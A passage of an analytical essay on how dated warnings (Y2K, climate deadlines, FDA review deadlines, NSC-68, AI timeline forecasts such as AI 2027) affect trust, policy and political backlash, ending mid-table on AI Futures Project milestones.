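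It isn't clear whether the sceptics are right about Y2K. Their strongest evidence is that Italy and Russia started late and spent far less than the United States or Britain, yet suffered no disaster. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), the economist John Quiggin argued that much of the spending had been unnecessary, since schools and small businesses that had not prepared also came through well. He thought many organisations could have waited and repaired whatever broke.

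The comparison is imperfect because countries that spent less often depended less on computers, and they bought much of their software from international suppliers who had already corrected it. Any country that had problems in January could also have used solutions that others had paid for. If every country had waited, there would have been no tested repairs to copy and too few programmers. It is impossible to measure how much difference this made, because we can't observe what would have happened that year without the repairs.

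The Y2K fault was real, since programs failed when testers moved their clocks forward, and the Sheffield case shows that an uncorrected error could do serious harm. It does not follow that civilization would have stopped, or that every dollar was well spent. Much of the later argument confuses these claims. Some people cite the faults to show that the danger was real, while others cite the lack of a catastrophe to show that it was exaggerated, and both can be correct.

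Those tests also suggest that an organisation can protect its credibility after a success by recording what broke in testing before the deadline. It can then show that record to people who doubt there was ever a problem. There is no equally direct evidence for climate and nuclear risks. For AI, safety tests that catch dangerous behaviour before release might provide such a record, but they could not show what would have happened if the developer had released the system anyway.

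### People who were certain

Some people appear to keep their faith whatever happens. The standard source is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and their assistants secretly joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago. Martin said beings from another planet had told her that a flood would destroy much of the country on 21 December 1954, and that a flying saucer would rescue the believers first.

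No saucer came. According to the book, Martin then received a message that the group's faith had saved the world, and members who had avoided publicity began telephoning newspapers. Of 11 people in the Chicago group who had faced the failure directly, only two gave up their belief, but many followers who had waited apart from the group lost theirs. Festinger and his colleagues explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. People who had left jobs and given away possessions could reduce this discomfort by winning converts, whose agreement would make the belief seem more reasonable.

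Thomas Kelly disputes this account in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), which draws on newly opened archives. He found that the group had tried to win converts well before the date and stopped soon after it, that Martin recanted, and that the group broke up. He also found that the researchers had interfered heavily, including by inventing psychic messages, and that Riecken had used his standing as a spiritual authority in the group to influence events. If Kelly is right, the most famous case cited as evidence that believers redouble their efforts after a failed date does not support that claim.

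An early study had already failed to find the same pattern. In 1960 more than 100 members of an American Pentecostal church spent 42 days in underground shelters, expecting a nuclear attack. The psychologists Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden reported in *Prophecy Fails Again* (1962) that the members came out still believing and thought God had tested them, but did not try to convert anyone.

Someone can keep a belief after a failed date without any special psychology. Suppose a listener is 99% sure that a forecaster is informed, and the forecaster gives a 95% chance that an event will happen by a certain date. If the date passes without the event, the listener should still be about 84% sure. This calculation doesn't account for listeners who become more convinced, because in this example a missed date always counts against the forecaster to some degree. That increase in conviction is the part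 of Festinger's account that Kelly's evidence undermines most.

Most people who hear a warning about climate change or AI are more like the followers who waited at home, because they have given up nothing for it and have no group to sustain them. A movement's most committed members may be a poor guide to how the public will react. Organisers who see those members still turning up after a deadline passes could easily miss how many other people have stopped listening.

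## How deadlines change what governments do

A scientific deadline can guide politicians directly only if they have heard of it. Kenny and Geese (2025), in *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas*, tested whether British members of Parliament knew of one such deadline. In 2022 the IPCC reported that global greenhouse gas emissions would have to peak by 2025 to limit warming to 1.5 °C. IPCC authors stressed the date in interviews, and news outlets from the *Guardian* to the *Daily Mail* covered it.

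In autumn 2023, a polling company asked a representative sample of 100 MPs from the House of Commons which year the IPCC had given, with six options at five-year intervals from 2025 to 2050. Kenny and Geese put the same question to 2,002 members of the British public and to people in Canada, Chile and Germany. The four public surveys covered more than 7,200 people, according to AlphaGalileo's *MPs and public overestimate time left for climate action, study finds*.

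| Who answered | 2025 (correct) | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British MPs | 14.9% | 30.8% | 23.3% | 31.1% |
| British public | 14.2% | 31.8% | 19.8% | 34.3% |
| Canadian public | 11.3% | 30.7% | 22.5% | 35.5% |
| Chilean public | 13.9% | 37.3% | 16.2% | 32.5% |
| German public | 9.9% | 26.3% | 26.2% | 37.6% |

People choosing at random would have picked 2025 about 17% of the time, so none of these groups did better than guessing. 2025 was the earliest option, so any wrong answer had to be too late, but about a third of people were wrong by at least 15 years. Kenny and Geese suggest that those who chose 2050 may have been thinking of Britain's target of net zero emissions by that year.

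The most common answer among MPs was 2030, the year in the "12 years" headlines. Some may have confused that deadline with the one they were asked about. Others may have ruled out 2025 because it was only two years away and emissions were still rising.

About 27% of the Labour MPs surveyed chose 2025, compared with 9% of the Conservatives. Those shares represent roughly eight and four people, so the gap could easily be smaller in the whole House, but Labour and Conservative voters differed in the same direction. The survey does not show that MPs who knew the date voted differently.

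### The case against giving governments a date

Asayama and colleagues argue that politicians may respond badly to deadlines. They draw on psychological research on scarcity, which found that people who are short of something concentrate on it, neglect whatever seems less urgent and borrow too readily. By analogy, a government short of time would judge climate policies by whether they meet the deadline, and pay less attention to whether they are fair or sustainable.

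A government facing a climate deadline would also look for ways to get more time. It could redefine its goal to allow warming to pass 1.5 °C temporarily, or turn to solar geoengineering, which means reflecting sunlight away from the Earth. Geoengineering would hold down the temperature without cutting emissions, so the government would appear to have met its deadline. But it would have to keep reflecting sunlight until enough carbon dioxide had been removed from the air, and stopping early would cause rapid warming.

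Declaring an emergency does not specify what anyone should do, so people with other aims can use it to justify geoengineering or more authoritarian government. If people believe that the deadline marks a point of no return, campaigners have little left to ask for once it passes. Asayama adds that a preoccupation with staying within a physical limit leaves little room to debate how people should live in a warmer climate.

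Mike Hulme, a co-author of the 2019 paper, went further in a column for *The Times*, arguing that when people think time is short, "any action will do" provided that it cuts emissions (Hulme, 2023). That does not follow, because a government that is short of time has reason to reject slow measures but can still compare the fast ones on cost, fairness and risk.

Hulme's version also fits poorly with the worry about geoengineering, which does not reduce emissions. The measures a deadline favours depend on what has to happen by the date. A deadline for staying below a certain temperature gives a government some reason to consider reflecting sunlight, but a deadline for halving emissions gives it none.

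Inferring how governments behave from how individuals behave is also doubtful. A climate minister who can think only about 2030 still has to get money from a finance minister who is thinking about next year's budget.

Defenders of deadlines reply that governments without a date put things off, because the burdens of acting come now and most of the benefits come after the next election. The US Congress evidently sees a similar problem in federal agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* describes how Congress can set deadlines for new regulations and penalize an agency that misses them. In *The climate emergency*, Hayes (2021) thinks emergency rhetoric is a poor basis for policy but still gives it part of the credit for recent political action on climate change.

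### Emergency declarations and dated targets

In May 2019 the UK Parliament became the first national parliament to declare a climate emergency. The declaration had no legal force and gave ministers no new powers, and ordinary lawmaking continued. The British case does not support the fear that declaring an emergency leads to authoritarian rule, though a government that wanted emergency powers might have used the declaration differently.

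Little of the policy that followed can be credited to the declaration either. The government put the 2050 net zero target into law a few weeks later, but it had asked its official climate advisers to look into such a target the previous autumn, after the IPCC's report on 1.5 °C. Most MPs in the survey, which took place four years after the declaration, thought the world had longer to act than the IPCC had said.

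Dated targets have a mixed record too. Kenny and Geese report that Britain, Canada, Chile and Germany were all on course to miss their emissions targets for 2030. These countries might have emitted even more without the targets, so missing them would not show that the targets were useless.

A deadline set in law also needs continuing political support. According to Ipsos' *UK's sense of urgency on net zero and support for climate policies*, the share of the British public who wanted net zero sooner than 2050 fell from 54% in 2021 to 29% in its latest survey. Some people may have become less concerned, while others may have noticed that the same goal now requires faster cuts than it did in 2021.

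*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) defines a deadline as a target time combined with a penalty for missing it. Most climate targets would not meet this definition, because a government that misses its 2030 target will usually suffer little more than embarrassment, and the ministers who set it may have left office by then.

### Drug approvals, where deadlines carry a penalty

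For the two decades before 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no time limits for reviewing new drugs. Congress then let it charge drug companies fees in return for faster decisions. The agency promises to decide on 90% of applications within ten months, or six for priority drugs. By 2008 the fees paid for about half of its $680 million budget for reviewing new drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks*. Congress has to renew the arrangement every five years, so the FDA could lose that money if it kept missing its deadlines.

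The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News. The deadlines do not explain the whole drop, because the fees also paid for more staff.

In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that FDA drug approvals bunched up just before the deadline and that the drugs approved then later had more safety problems. They counted a drug as having a problem if it received a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind, or left the market. By that measure, 14% of drugs approved near the deadline had problems, compared with 3% of the others.

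The FDA said it could not reproduce these figures. One of its officials also objected that the vast majority of new drugs win approval at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter admitted missing four or five warnings but said the FDA's own records lacked many too. In July he published corrected figures for 1993 to 2005, in which 15% of 88 drugs approved near the deadline had problems, compared with 5% of 226 others.

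These percentages mean that about 13 of the drugs approved near the deadline had problems, as did 11 of the others. If the drugs approved near the deadline had been as safe as the rest, only about four of them would have had problems. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, but the deadline may not be the cause. A drug with worrying or ambiguous trial results takes longer to review, so it is more likely to reach the deadline, and it might have caused more problems no matter when the FDA approved it.

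Carpenter and colleagues tried to address this in 2012, partly by matching similar drugs, and again found that drugs approved just before the deadline had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. They suspected that reviewers had cut short the final stage of review, which settles a drug's label and risk-management plans. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that this analysis contained data errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. In their corrected data, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, which had an interest in the result, but that does not make the corrections wrong.

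Deadlines that regulators set for themselves provide some independent evidence. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that 18.6% of drug approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea came in December, more than twice that month's share of the year. Approvals also surged at the end of each month and before national holidays. Drugs approved in these surges had more adverse effects, which Cohen and colleagues attributed to officials finishing pending reviews before these deadlines.

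The date of Christmas does not depend on a drug's safety, so this pattern is harder to explain by the difficulty of individual applications. Officials could still be choosing to clear the doubtful applications last. If officials rush approvals because of holidays and year-end totals, abolishing formal deadlines would not end the practice.

Carpenter did not want to abolish the deadlines. The Harvard News Office quotes him as saying that other mechanisms might strike a better balance between speed and rigour. Patients can also die waiting for a good drug, so a deadline could do more good than harm even if it causes some mistakes.

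The 2012 paper explains why an agency might nevertheless hurry too much. Everyone can see when it misses a deadline, and the punishment comes quickly, whereas the harm from a poor decision is uncertain and may take years to appear. A ministry that has to publish AI safety rules by a fixed date would face the same temptation. The drug studies therefore give some support to both sides of the climate argument, because officials do act when there is a penalty for missing a date, but they probably act less carefully.

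### 1954 and American rearmament

A date can also give a government a reason to arm. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, President Truman ordered a review of American strategy. Paul Nitze, who ran the State Department's planning staff, led the work. The report, NSC-68, reached Truman on 7 April 1950 and identified 1954 as a year of special danger.

The date came from a calculation based on intelligence estimates of the Soviet atomic stockpile. The National Security Council's *Excerpts from NSC-68* lists these as 10 to 20 bombs in mid-1950, 70 to 135 in mid-1953 and 200 in mid-1954. Planners assumed that 40 to 60% of the bombs would reach their targets. According to a passage reprinted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nitze’s “Bludgeon”*, 200 bombs would therefore mean about 100 explosions in the United States, enough to "seriously damage this country".

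The 1954 date was less certain than it appeared. The estimate gave a range for every year except 1954, the year that mattered most. If the lower figures had kept growing at the same accelerating rate, the Soviet Union would have had about 100 bombs in mid-1954 and reached 200 only in early 1957.

Unlike an AI forecast, the National Security Council's *NSC 68* also sought to postpone the date it gave. It called for a rapid build-up of American and allied strength so that the dangerous year would be "pushed into the future", as quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War*. It also recommended making and stockpiling hydrogen bombs if these proved feasible.

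Officials used the date in their planning. The board responsible for mobilizing the country's resources treated mid-1954 as the latest "critical date", according to records published by the State Department. In a draft budget from the same records, civil defence spending was to rise from nothing in 1950 to a peak of $3.6 billion in fiscal year 1954, which ended in June 1954.

American defence spending then roughly tripled, but the date explains only part of the increase because the Korean War began on 25 June 1950. Dean Acheson, Truman's secretary of state, later said, "Korea saved us." Truman had wanted to hold spending down and had responded to NSC-68 by asking what it would cost. He signed it on 30 September, three months into the war.

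Fordham (1997), in *Domestic Politics, International Pressure, and Policy Change*, argues that Truman had already decided to rearm in the spring of 1950, before North Korea invaded South Korea. In May he told budget officials that the programme was smaller than some people seemed to think. His staff began preparing a major speech on it and dropped national health insurance and other expensive proposals from their list of urgent legislation. On 16 June, nine days before the invasion, he brought Averell Harriman into the White House, partly to help carry out the programme.

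This is good evidence that Truman intended some increase, but much weaker evidence that he would have got a large one, since Congress was inclined to make further cuts. Fordham accepts that nobody can know whether Congress would have agreed without the war.

Fordham's account also suggests that the date itself probably changed few minds. A week after announcing the Soviet test, Truman approved a plan to cut the military budget. The main supporters of rearmament had already wanted more spending before the test, and they prevailed in 1950 largely because several of their opponents had lost influence or left their posts. By this account, people who were already convinced used the 1954 date to persuade others. Acheson wrote that the purpose of NSC-68 was to "bludgeon the mass mind" of senior officials.

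The Korean War probably determined how much the United States spent and how soon, while NSC-68 influenced what the money was for. Truman's first requests after the invasion included $4 billion in military aid, most of it for the NATO allies and not for Korea. NSC-68 gave a date for the danger but didn't estimate the cost of the response. According to the chapter *NSC-68* in *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Nitze, he believed the country needed about $50 billion a year but left the figure out of the report because other officials would not have approved it.

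The same chapter describes Nitze's meetings with outside experts, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Some of them raised versions of what scholars now call the security dilemma, in which a country that arms to protect itself may frighten its rival into arming too. A build-up meant to postpone the dangerous year could therefore bring it closer, but Nitze was not persuaded.

### Short AI timelines as a reason to race

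Some writers on AI have made an argument much like Nitze's. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that AI as capable as a human expert was plausible by 2027 and that much more powerful systems could follow soon after. He expected those more powerful systems to give whoever had them a decisive military advantage. He therefore wanted the United States to guard its AI secrets, build enough computing power at home and stay well ahead of China.

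In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, used a similar date to argue for a narrower policy of keeping chips from China. He expected that AI better than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027 and would need millions of chips. He argued that if China could not get them, the United States and its allies might be the only ones with such systems, at least for a time.

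Amodei's argument for export controls depends on when the decisive systems arrive. The controls are most useful if that happens before China can make enough advanced chips of its own. If the systems were coming in 2045, China would have two decades to build an industry that no longer needed American technology, and the controls might even encourage it to do so. People who reject the short timeline therefore have a reason to doubt the policy, even if they share Amodei's view of China.

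The comparison with 1950 fails because an AI race may itself bring the danger closer. Nitze feared a weapon in Soviet hands, and building more American bombs did not in itself help the Soviet Union build its own. With AI, the danger may also come from the system, whoever builds it. If so, a country that speeds up to beat its rival leaves less time to make the technology safe. Aschenbrenner answered that a comfortable lead would let the United States slow down at the critical moment. That works only if the lead is real, American developers agree to use it for safety, and the rival does not catch up while they do.

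The same short timeline can support opposite policies. The scenario *AI 2027* imagined a race between the United States and China in which pressure to stay ahead might lead developers to ignore signs that their systems were dangerous. Readers who fear Chinese control of AI more than loss of human control will see a near date as a reason to hurry, while those who fear loss of human control more will see it as a reason to stop. They disagree about which outcome is worse, so a more accurate date would not settle the argument.

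### The six-month pause and the end of 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The pause was to begin immediately and last at least six months, while developers and outside experts agreed on safety rules. The letter also called for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Thousands of people signed it, including prominent AI researchers.

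The length of the letter's proposed six-month pause was not based on a forecast of when AI would become dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, declined to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. Others objected that careful developers would stop while less careful ones caught up.

No leading laboratory announced the pause, and no government imposed one. By early November 2023, President Biden had ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests, and Britain had hosted an international summit on AI safety. Neither measure stopped anyone from training a larger model. The letter may have helped put AI safety on the political agenda, but ChatGPT had already made AI a major news story, so it is hard to say how much the letter added.

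The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched during the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on uses and behaviours of AI that should never be allowed. It also asked for the agreement to be in operation by then, with strong enforcement. More than 200 prominent people supported the call, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state.

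That gave governments 15 months to negotiate limits, find ways to check compliance and start enforcing them. In early December 2026, with less than four weeks left, no such agreement appeared to be in force or close to signature. Governments had not promised to meet the date and faced no penalty for missing it, so it was never a deadline for them under Carpenter and colleagues' definition.

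## Political backlash against dated warnings

Backlash differs from the loss of trust described earlier because people can turn against a warning they never trusted. It takes at least three forms. People may resist a warning because they feel pushed around, a reaction psychologists call reactance. They may reject it because they associate it with the other party. Organised groups may also collect warnings whose dates have passed and use them to discredit a whole field.

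To show reactance, an experiment must find that a message makes people feel their freedom is more threatened, angers them more and prompts more counterarguments than a milder message does. To show partisan rejection, it must find that the same message changes the views of one party's supporters differently from the other's, not just that one side was more sceptical to begin with. Organised political use of warnings leaves documents that show who quoted which warning and what they were arguing for.

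The paper trail is clear. The experiments on reactance and party give mixed results, and none of those described here tested a date.

### Resistance to pressure

According to Climate Matters' *When communication meets reactance*, people who feel reactance try to recover their sense of freedom by ignoring the message, attacking its sender or even doing the opposite of what they are asked to do.

*Threatening Messages in Climate Change Communication* (Scharks, 2016) found that right-leaning Americans who showed reactance to frightening climate advertisements supported climate policy less afterwards than those who showed none or who had seen an unrelated advertisement. But Scharks could randomize only the advertisements, and people whom a climate advertisement angers probably differ from other conservatives in other ways, which could also explain their lower support. In another of his experiments,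 advertisements suggesting that people could solve the problem together also lowered support among right-leaning participants, so alarm cannot be the only thing that provokes them.

In *The effects of fear appeals on reactance in climate change communication*, Bilfinger, Brummernhenrich and Jucks (2024) separately varied how threatening a message was and whom it asked to act. The more threatening version increased fear, while asking individuals to change their behaviour instead of asking for new policies increased reactance. In a separate experiment with 623 people, Bilfinger and colleagues again found that appeals to individuals made people feel their freedom was more threatened. If the same holds for deadlines, "governments must halve emissions by 2030" should provoke less resistance than "you must stop flying by 2030".

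Even a plain statement of fact may cause reactance. One American experiment found reactance among people who doubted climate change after they read that scientists agree about it, but *Exposure to Scientific Consensus Does Not Cause Psychological Reactance* (2019) did not reproduce the result in a large national sample. Rode et al. (2022) say it is still disputed how strongly conservatives react this way, or whether they do at all.

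Reactance may also have little effect on an audience's support for a campaign. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence*, a study of vaccination, reports that a message about scientific agreement increased reactance, but it found no evidence that reactance was related to changes in people's attitudes or intentions.

### Differences between parties

Chan and Lin (2022) gave 762 Americans a passage about climate change, adding words such as "serious" and "grave" for half of them. The stronger wording increased reactance and reduced climate-friendly intentions among Republicans. This is direct evidence of partisan backlash, but the sample was small for detecting a difference between parties. If it were split evenly between two parties, the wording's effect would need to differ between them by almost 0.3 standard deviations to be statistically significant, and few climate messages have an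 effect that large on anyone. Voelkel and colleagues ran a much larger test and found little difference between parties.

*Upping the ante?* (Feldman and Hart, 2021) compared news posts that used "climate emergency", "climate crisis" or "climate change". According to Axios' *What moves the climate communications needle* (2021), the choice of term had no effect on fear, hope, support for policy or intended political action. "Emergency" made the news seem slightly less credible. *New Report Reveals Media’s Climate Alarmism Irks Readers* (Hoffman, 2021) nevertheless presented the study as evidence that alarmist wording makes people "less engaged in environmental advocacy", although it also quoted the finding of no effect.

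In the most recent experiment, reported in *Psychological inoculation against climate doom*, O'Boyle, Shores and van der Linden (2026) showed 521 British adults four ordinary climate headlines and four "doom" headlines, and asked them to rate how manipulative each was from 1 to 7. About half had first watched a video on emotional manipulation in the news. The rest gave the ordinary headlines an average rating of 3.31 and the doom headlines 4.40.

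Right-leaning participants found both ordinary and doom headlines more manipulative than left-leaning participants did. But switching from ordinary to doom headlines raised the average manipulativeness rating from 2.71 to 3.99 on the left, and only from 4.00 to 4.75 on the right. The alarming headlines therefore lost more goodwill among people who were sympathetic to start with. Researchers who tested only the doom headlines would have found the right more hostile and might have attributed that to the alarming language.

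O'Boyle and colleagues also found that people who thought the doom headlines more manipulative intended to do less for the environment, by 0.13 points on a five-point scale for each extra point of perceived manipulation. They suggest that doom messages may weaken people's intentions, but the results of their own video experiment cast doubt on this. Watching the video raised the perceived manipulation of doom headlines by almost a full point. If perceived manipulation weakened intentions, the video should have lowered them by about 0.12 points. Instead, intentions were 0.04 points higher in the group that watched it, a difference easily explained by chance. More likely, people who already planned to do little were quicker to call the headlines manipulative.

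### Lists of failed predictions

In September 2019, just before a global climate strike, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American think tank that opposes much environmental regulation, published a list of old warnings titled *Wrong Again*. The list drew on newspaper clippings first collected by the blogger Tony Heller. According to its summary, no apocalyptic predictions with due dates had come true, and the people who made them often held respected positions in government and science.

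The headings of its 29 entries describe quite different kinds of claim:

| What the heading gives | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An event by a date that had passed | 14 | "Dire famine by 1975" |
| A date by which people had to act | 3 | 50 days to save the planet (October 2009) |
| An event by a date still to come | 2 | A new ice age by 2070 |
| No date | 10 | "Another Ice Age?" |

Five of these entries forecast an ice-free Arctic by years between 2013 and 2018, and all five were wrong. But the British prime minister Gordon Brown used "50 days" to mean the time left before a United Nations climate summit. Myles Allen told Herr that similar slogans before the Paris Agreement also counted down to a negotiation, not a physical disaster.

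At least one entry changes the meaning of its source. Its heading is that rising seas would "obliterate" nations by 2000, but the 1989 Associated Press story behind it reported a UN official, Noel Brown, as saying that seas could wipe out whole nations "if the global warming trend is not reversed by the year 2000". Snopes' *Did UN Official Say Nations Would Vanish If Global Warming Not Reversed* (2019) points out that the studies cited in the story made projections as far ahead as 2100. Brown was not a climate scientist. In 1990, the IPCC's first report projected a rise of 0.66 metres by 2100 under high emissions, close to the 0.74 metres in its 2013 report.

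The list also presents a 1974 warning about the ozone layer as a danger that never materialized. Governments agreed in 1987 to restrict the chemicals that deplete ozone, so this may be another case of the prevention paradox.

Other writers used the list to argue about policy. In the syndicated column *Idiotic Environmental Predictions*, Williams (2019) asked readers how many "government restrictions and taxes" they would have urged to avoid the predicted calamities. That is a reasonable question about a forecast, but a list of failed forecasts cannot show how often forecasts fail. The commentator Charlie Kirk went further in 2022, saying of environmentalists that "not a single one of their predictions" ever comes true. In *Many climate predictions do come true*, Hugo (2022) rated this claim false because scientists had correctly predicted the pace of warming, among other things.

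Critics of dated warnings keep gaining new examples to cite. After the biologist Paul Ehrlich died in 2026, Lasee (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich's Failed Doomsday Predictions Expose the Media's Climate Alarmism Double Standard*, used his failed forecasts about overpopulation against current climate warnings. In 2030, critics will be able to add the "12 years" slogan to their lists of failed predictions. Pidcock told Herr in 2019 that when people set deadlines like that and nothing happens, "it detracts from the credibility of the science".

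### Greta Thunberg's deleted post

The best-documented case began with a January 2018 lecture in Chicago by James Anderson, a Harvard chemist whose research had contributed to the ozone treaty. The journalist McMahon reported in *We Have Five Years To Save Ourselves From Climate Change* that Anderson said the world had to transform its industry within five years, on the scale of the Second World War. McMahon also quoted him as putting the chance of any permanent Arctic ice after 2022 at "essentially zero".

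A month later a small news site, Grit Post, rewrote this under the headline "Humans Will Go Extinct if We Don't Fix Climate Change by 2023". On 21 June 2018 Thunberg, then 15 and not yet famous, posted a link to the article and quoted its claim that a top climate scientist was warning that climate change would "wipe out all of humanity" unless people stopped using fossil fuels within five years. *Viral Posts Distort Greta Thunberg Tweet Warning About Climate Change* (2023) reports that Anderson has called the extinction claim a "complete fabrication".

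Thunberg deleted the post in March 2023. Young (2023) reported the deletion in the *Post Millennial*, whose headline described the post as "saying world will end in 2023". On the post's fifth anniversary, 21 June 2023, Donald Trump Jr. shared a headline claiming she had predicted that the end of the world would begin that day, and more than 99,000 people liked it. Full Fact's *Greta Thunberg didn’t predict the world would end in June 2023* records that the British MP Craig Mackinlay wrote, "Another doomsday prediction - wrong".

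These critics treated a deadline for action as the predicted date of the disaster. Some supporters of climate action had made the same mistake with "12 years", so it doesn't always come from hostility. Thunberg's post actually implied that because people had kept burning fossil fuels, extinction was now certain at some unstated time. The passing of a date couldn't refute that claim, but the claim had no scientific support.

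Some critics quoted Thunberg accurately. Washington Free Beacon's *It's Been 5 Years Since Greta Thunberg Warned* (2023) included the condition in her warning, reported Anderson's denial and objected that humanity would not die out merely because it had missed the deadline. It also identified the forecast in the story that had failed, about Arctic ice. Anderson says he was describing floating ice and what would happen if it kept disappearing at the observed rate. By both the story's account and his, the ice should have been gone by 2023, but it was not.

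The post later reappeared in the Washington Free Beacon's *Top 10 Catastrophic Climate Predictions That Failed*. In that version, "by 2023" comes at the end of the sentence, so a reader could take it as the deadline for giving up fossil fuels or as the date humanity would end.

### "Proven wrong" in August 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and many people found it a smaller advance than they had expected. That Saturday, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote that "Doomer narratives were wrong" (Axios, *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, 2025).

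The full post, which appears in New Savanna's *David Sacks on the current state of AI* (2025), is narrower than that phrase. Sacks argued against the idea of a "rapid take-off", in which one leading model improves itself, leaves its rivals behind and soon becomes a superintelligence. He named no forecaster or date. He observed that the leading models performed about equally well and that companies kept overtaking one another, but added that "this could change".

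Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, called the notion of imminent artificial general intelligence (AGI) harmful and "now effectively proven wrong" (quoted in Zvi, 2025, *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*). AGI is, roughly, AI that can do most mental work as well as people.

The best-known dates had not passed. *AI 2027* and Aschenbrenner had pointed to 2027, and Amodei to 2026 or 2027. GPT-5 had instead fallen short of expectations that OpenAI had helped to create. Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*, recalls that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had written in January that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* argued that progress was still rapid, and that OpenAI's mistake was to use the name GPT-5 before it had a bigger improvement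 to show.

Sacks's evidence also had little bearing on the forecasts he rejected. In those forecasts, the leader pulls away only once AI can do much of the research, so close competition in August 2025 was compatible with a take-off in 2027.

Progress since then has been faster than most forecasters expected. In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts with results in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In August 2025 he had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had scored 94% by September 2026. Todd adds that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem that month, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, though formal validation could take several years. In a December 2024 survey, AI researchers' median estimate for such a result was about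 2054.

Todd reports that events have moved at 70 to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. If that pace continued, an event the scenario placed at the end of 2027 would happen between spring 2028 and early 2029. A delay of that length would be far from enough to disprove the idea that AGI is imminent.

Sacks's own description has proved more accurate. In early December 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were still competing for the lead, and no company had pulled far ahead. He had also called predictions of mass job loss overhyped, and Todd found no large effect on employment so far. Neither observation rules out a later take-off.

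GPT-5 probably did not determine the administration's policy. Trump had revoked President Biden's order on AI safety in January 2025, and the White House had published a plan to speed up AI development two weeks before the launch. Sacks also kept making the argument as the evidence changed. According to Roytburg's *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (2025), in November he blamed public dislike of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", and Fortune (2026) reported in January that he was still warning that pessimism could lose America the AI race. His August statements look like a justification for a position he already held. They may still have made other officials less inclined to prepare, as Transformer expected, but that would be hard to measure.

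People could also draw the opposite conclusion from the same disappointment. The Bloomberg Government opinion article *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI* argued that Congress should hold AI companies legally accountable for their hype.

### Whether failed dates create opponents

None of these cases shows that a failed date turned anyone against a policy. Ronald Bailey, an adjunct scholar at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, told a congressional subcommittee in written testimony that he had published the book *Eco-Scam* in 1993 (Bailey 2004). Twelve of the 29 warnings in the institute's later list were made after the book was published, so they cannot have helped form his views, though earlier failures may have.

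Leaving out the date would not have protected the forecasters either. A third of the list's entries have no date in their headings, and Sacks declared a forecast wrong without mentioning a date. A date does make the attack easier, because it gives critics an anniversary to mark and a claim short enough for a headline.

People who have not taken a side are the ones whose opinions might change, and the number of likes on Trump Jr.'s post is poor evidence about them. An experiment could show one group of these people a list of expired dates, a second group a list of undated warnings that failed, and a third group neither, then ask them all how much they trust a current forecast and whether they support the policy it recommends. Comparing the first two groups would show how much the dates add to the effect of a failed warning.

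## Publishing AI timelines and saying how many years are left

The *AI 2027* forecasters have revised their dates several times, publishing their reasons each time, and have graded their own scenario. They first moved the dates later, which their critics took as an admission of error, and then moved them earlier. Since 2027 has not begun, nobody knows yet whether the year in the title was wrong.

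### The forecast and its revisions

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described in *AI 2027* how AI might take over AI research during 2027 and then improve itself far beyond human ability. They published the scenario on 3 April 2025, after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It had two endings, a slowdown and a race. They said they were trying to be accurate and were not recommending either ending.

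The year in the title of *AI 2027* was the team's modal year, as co-author Scott Alexander explained at the time in *Introducing AI 2027* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. While the team was writing, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median slipped from 2027 to 2028, and other authors had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. They kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, and "because it would be annoying to change". Alexander suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means about a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that quickly. That is close to the 21% chance in the lognormal example at the start, where the forecaster also published the most likely date.

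People who saw only the title could not have known that 2027 was the single year the authors had thought most likely, and that their median estimates had been somewhat later. On 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication, the authors added a note explaining this and saying that they did not know exactly when AI would match people.

Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, forecasts several different milestones, so a date for one can easily look like a new date for another.

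| Milestone | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | A leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software |
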